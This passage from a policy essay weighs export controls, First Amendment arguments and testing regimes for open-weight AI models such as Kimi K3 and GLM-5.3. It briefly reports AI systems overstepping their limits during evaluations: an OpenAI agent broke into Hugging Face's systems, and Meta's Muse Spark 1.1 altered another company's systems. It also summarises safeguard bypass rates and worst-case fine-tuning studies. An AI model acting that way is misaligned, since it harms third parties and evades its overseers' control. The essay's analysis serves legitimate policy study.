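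The government has since moved to close one of the routes that *Whack-a-Chip* described. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, even if the chips never enter China.

### The case against controlling software

Gupta and colleagues give two reasons not to control AI software. One is that the same model can serve peaceful and military purposes. A rule that denied a ship-detection model to a foreign navy would also deny it to coast guards and conservation groups that could use it against illegal fishing.

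That is a real drawback, but it isn't enough reason to treat software differently, because export controls exist largely to deal with dual-use goods. A chip that trains a targeting model can also train a medical one, yet Gupta and Reddie supported chip controls in 2023. The stronger reason, which they gave then, is that models spread freely online, and a license rule can't get the weights back once a developer has published them.

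The other reason is legal. Gupta and colleagues write that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, established in *Bernstein v. United States* that the First Amendment protects code as speech. They warn that because AI is also code, courts might reject attempts to control it.

The precedent is weaker than they suggest. In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein recounts how Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley in the 1990s, sued after the State Department, applying its export rules, refused him permission to publish an encryption program. Bernstein won, and a panel of Ninth Circuit judges upheld the result in a ruling limited to source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The court then agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew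 the panel's opinion. The government settled before the rehearing, so the opinion has no legal force.

Its reasoning was still influential. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third court agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against distributing it. Source code therefore has some protection in parts of the country, but courts can still uphold restrictions on it.

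Rozenshtein argues that even this much does not extend to weights. Programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas weights mainly tell a machine what to do, and even an expert can't read them. He argues that weights don't count as speech just because people could learn something from studying them. He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor, who points out that handing someone a padlock may be the best way to show how it works, but that doesn't make a padlock speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes the weights.

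Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, since a ban on distributing weights might violate the rights of people who need the weights to use a model, though in 2024 most users could use a service such as ChatGPT instead. That answer has weakened a little as open-weight models have become more popular. Other scholars are less certain that regulation is constitutional. Paradis (2024) saw urgent First Amendment questions in lawmakers' efforts to regulate language models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

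Rozenshtein has the better argument about weights. An open release usually contains readable code too, and Gupta's point is stronger for that code. But the government could restrict the weights without restricting the code, and a user without the weights would have to pay to train the model again.

### Controls on models since 2025

Gupta and colleagues also predicted that the United States would probably not control AI software. This soon proved wrong for closed models, when the January 2025 framework controlled the weights of those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration abandoned the framework, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the laws behind it remain in force, so the government can impose similar controls again.

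In June 2026, the US government issued an order restricting access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person access, even inside the United States. It could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. The episode supports Gupta's view that software controls are a blunt tool, since American customers lost access to American models. It also shows that the government can enforce such an order against a closed model, which its developer can switch off.

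### Testing as the alternative

Instead of broader controls, Gupta and colleagues proposed that the government estimate what Chinese developers could do with AI. Officials would name the uses of AI that threaten public safety and set a regularly updated test for each one. Researchers would then try to do well on those tests using only the kinds of chips available in China, and their best results would provide the estimate.

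Such an estimate would be a lower bound, because Chinese engineers might find a method that the Americans missed. It would also depend on a good guess about how many chips China has. Still, it would measure dangerous abilities directly, which a count of chips or training operations can't do.

In 2026, Gupta and Reddie developed this into a fuller plan. A chemical weapons test would measure whether a model can come up with a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one, not just whether it can answer factual questions about nerve agents. A cyber test would measure how quickly a model writes working attacks on deliberately flawed software. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, would design the tests, and researchers would run them on a secure government computing system. Chipmakers would have to provide new hardware for testing before getting an export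 license. Gupta and Reddie admit that developers might tune their models to the tests, and that central testing could become a bottleneck.

The plan is in tension with *Whack-a-Chip*. If the tests showed that a cluster of mid-range chips could find software vulnerabilities automatically, Gupta and Reddie would want the Commerce Department to change its thresholds immediately to cover the hardware needed. That could mean restricting many more chips, an approach they and Walker had rejected in 2024 as expensive and unlikely to work.

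It also softens their opposition to software controls. Gupta and Reddie would require anyone seeking to "deploy or export advanced capabilities" to show that these do not materially increase risk, and they expect the test results to justify limits on release. They don't explain how this would apply to open weights. Read literally, the requirement would make American developers prove that a model is safe enough before publishing it, a heavier burden than current US export rules impose. By contrast, MacCarthy (2026) reports in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the Trump administration's safety review is voluntary and apparently leaves out open-weight models altogether.

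## How Gupta's position compares with others in the open-weight dispute

Supporting a duty to show that a model is safe before publishing it would put Gupta and Reddie at odds with much of the American technology industry. In July 2026, after Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, more than 200 companies and other organizations signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to go through safety testing. Other writers want to decide model by model how widely a developer may release the weights. Gupta's six works all appeared before this exchange, so any agreement between them and one side does not show that Gupta has taken that side.

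### Kimi K3 and the American response

Moonshot first offered K3 through its own servers on July 16. It published the full weights on July 27 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) puts the files at 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory.

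Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Anthropic's Fable 5. Independent testing put K3 close to the leaders on general work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites an index of economically useful tasks on which K3 scored 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63. K3 cost a little over a third as much per task as Opus 5.

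K3 was much further behind at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests by the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI. In one, models tried to build working attacks from 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models, with their safeguards switched off, reached it for an average of 20 flaws. In the other test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result shows a threat only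 to small, poorly protected organizations. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks in either test.

American officials mostly responded by targeting Moonshot. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused it of violating export controls by using Nvidia chips to develop K3, according to ChinaTechNews' *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026), a commentary that opposes a crackdown. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly addressed the charge by then. Uren thought the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which bars American firms from supplying listed companies with controlled goods without a license. There were also reports that officials might ban American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, though none of these measures could take back the weights.

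### Openness as a security asset

Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Palantir, the security company CrowdStrike and others signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated July 24. K3's debut prompted the letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The signatories admit that open weights have "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders who can examine a model will find its weaknesses sooner. They ask the government to help startups and researchers get computing power and to avoid premature restrictions.

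R Street Institute warns that the June order that took Anthropic's two models offline helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models and showed foreign customers that Washington had a kill switch for American AI. CSIS argues that the open-model debate also matters to the Pentagon because rules for the commercial market could affect defense production. The most persuasive security argument on this side is that a military user would still have an open-weight model even if the vendor closed or a government ordered a shutdown.

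Defenders have benefited from open-weight models in at least one case. In July, an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in its response. The episode doesn't show that a closed model would have done worse.

The letter argues less convincingly that defenders gain more than attackers. Amodei replied in a statement Anthropic published on July 27 that attackers seem at least as likely to gain more. He worries most about biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while producing and distributing a defense takes years. The signatories rely on the history of open-source software, but a software company can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it.

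Gupta is closest to the signatories on software controls, which *Whack-a-Chip* also opposes. Gupta and his colleagues, however, argued that AI is dual-use and that the Constitution may protect it, not that openness makes AI safer. They also valued Chinese releases as a source of intelligence, a benefit the signatories do not mention. The main conflict is over the burden of proof. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Gupta and Reddie's 2026 plan would put the burden on developers before release.

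### Mandatory testing

In his statement, Amodei rejects a ban on open-weight models. He calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good and points out that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese ones would do nothing about criminals. He is nonetheless often taken for an opponent of open weights, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to oppose them because it sells closed models.

His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, whether or not anyone publishes the weights. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and to stop industrial-scale distillation of American models. To deal with misuse, he would require every sufficiently capable model to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, but exempt less capable models such as those from startups and universities.

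In his statement, Amodei does not specify what should happen to a model that fails. MacCarthy would ban it. He argues that a ban could partly work because most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. Some criminals would still find copies, as they find other illegal goods, but ordinary companies would avoid them.

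One objection is that testing an open-weight model is pointless if anyone can strip out its safeguards afterward. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat the safeguards on closed models by distilling or fine-tuning them. That isn't very convincing, since the developer of a closed model can cut off a customer who does it. A better answer is to test the model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did in August 2025 before releasing its gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how its researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible, using biology tasks with web browsing and hacking exercises. Even then, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level for biological risk.

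Others object to the bureaucracy. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Kahn (2026) answers in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

A harder problem is that American law does not bind Moonshot. MacCarthy would make passing the tests a condition of entering the American market, which he thinks would give China a reason to cooperate. Amodei also says testing would have to be global to be effective. Global testing may be more realistic than it sounds. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Reuters reported in July that China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, including a ban on public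 release. Beijing may want those limits to protect its technology rather than to improve safety, but they could have a similar effect on open weights.

Gupta agrees with Amodei and MacCarthy that the government should find out what models can do. The sharpest disagreement is over chip controls, which Amodei calls the "most efficient and direct" way to stop China from overtaking the United States. Gupta and colleagues think the controls leak too badly to be worth broadening. Gupta's emphasis on data also makes the exemption for less capable models look risky, because the exemption would cover a tool like the warship detector.

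### Release in stages

A third group would use test results to decide how widely a model may be distributed. The Just Security article supplies part of the reasoning by judging marginal risk separately for each kind of actor. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, also rejects a choice between fully open and fully closed in *Beyond the Binary* (2026). It infers from research on open science and open-source software that open-weight models probably have large economic benefits, but acknowledges that few studies have measured these benefits directly. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes a tiered approach in which evaluators judge whether a model of a given capability level can be released safely under current conditions. Bodies that already monitor chemical weapons or defend military networks would share what they know about new threats.

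Z.ai tried something like this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3. It had trained the model to find software vulnerabilities and at first gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights to strengthen the safeguards first, because the model had become better at finding flaws than planned. Z.ai published the weights two weeks later, on August 28.

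The delay does not seem to have achieved much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their finding fits CAISI's earlier warning about open-weight safeguards. Staged release can still allow time for repairs, but two weeks is very little, and the final stage is a safeguard only if the developer is prepared to cancel it.

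This group is closest to Gupta on testing, given the use-by-use tests in *Whack-a-Chip* and the emphasis on marginal risk in the data-centric paper. But Gupta's work points to a weakness in any tier assigned at release. A model that is harmless then may become dangerous when someone gives it new data, and by then nobody can move it to a stricter tier.

### How the 2024 arguments have aged

Open-weight models are now close enough to the best closed ones to make these questions urgent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the open-weight model GLM-5.2 with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks, and one released almost seven months earlier on longer simulated attacks. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A simulated attack cost about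 $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with the comparable Anthropic models.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months in overall capability since January 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber capability. The cyber estimates use different tests, so they don't establish that the gap has widened again.

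A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much more the leading models can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that two closed OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. If open-weight models stay the same number of months behind, one with that ability will be available to download in 2027.

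The Chinese releases strengthen Gupta's practical argument against software controls, since restrictions on American weights would not have stopped K3 or GLM-5.3.

The argument that a capable model does no harm until someone combines it with specific data has held up less well. It is still literally true, because a hacking model needs code to attack. But the source code of much of the world's software is public, and no regulator could restrict access to it. Controlling data may work for ship detection, but regulators trying to limit hacking have almost nothing to control except the model.

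Marginal risk has also become harder to apply, because regulators now have to compare a new open-weight model with the last one as well as with search engines and older software. The increase from one model to the next can look small. K3 scored 32 percent on the test of Chrome flaws and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 then scored 54 percent. A regulator who approved each release because it added little to the one before could end up approving a very large total increase.

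So far, the harm from open weights is smaller than some people feared. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), whose publication Interconnects AI signed the July letter, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked in April, since GLM-5.3 reached a similar level and little public evidence of damage followed. In late October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by this but was "nervous about it". He also describes an experiment in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, though an attacker would still have to lure victims to the site.

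The absence of known disasters is only modest reassurance, because GLM-5.3 has been public for three months and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. There is even less evidence about biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky biology tasks. The test didn't measure how much the model's help would add to what a novice could already do.

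### What each side would advise on K3

The letter's signatories would let Americans use K3 and help American companies build a better open-weight model. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) likewise advises Britain not to copy any tighter American limits on Chinese AI. Amodei would have tested K3 before release, and would now target chip smuggling and distillation rather than the downloaded files. If K3 failed testing, MacCarthy would go further and order Hugging Face and the cloud companies to stop offering it. Under a tiered system, the result of the simulated network attack might have justified giving security teams K3 some months before everyone else.

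Gupta has published no advice on K3, but the six works suggest he would advise the government not to try to block the download. He would have analysts study the technical report and training software that Moonshot published with the weights for clues about the chips it used, as he and his colleagues did with Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. He would also have researchers test K3 on specific harmful tasks, together with the data and tools an attacker might add. Kratsios's accusation would not settle the argument over chip controls. If Moonshot used restricted chips, Gupta could say that the controls fail to keep them out of Chinese hands, though Amodei could take this as a reason to enforce the controls properly. If Moonshot used permitted chips, Gupta could say that the controls don't matter.

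The government would have much more power over an equally capable model from an American company, since it could require tests before the weights went online. MacCarthy reported in August that Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. A contractor's mistake had let an earlier closed version, Muse Spark 1.1, access the internet during a security test, and it altered another company's systems. MacCarthy sees no reason to test the new version less rigorously just because Meta will give it away.

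Gupta's 2024 argument against software controls would leave Meta free to publish, but his 2026 plan would require it to justify the release first. Meta could probably justify releasing a model no better than K3, because anyone could already download that capability from Moonshot. OpenAI would find it far harder to justify releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, which has no open-weight equal. The letter's signatories, including OpenAI, set no level of capability at which they would accept a limit.
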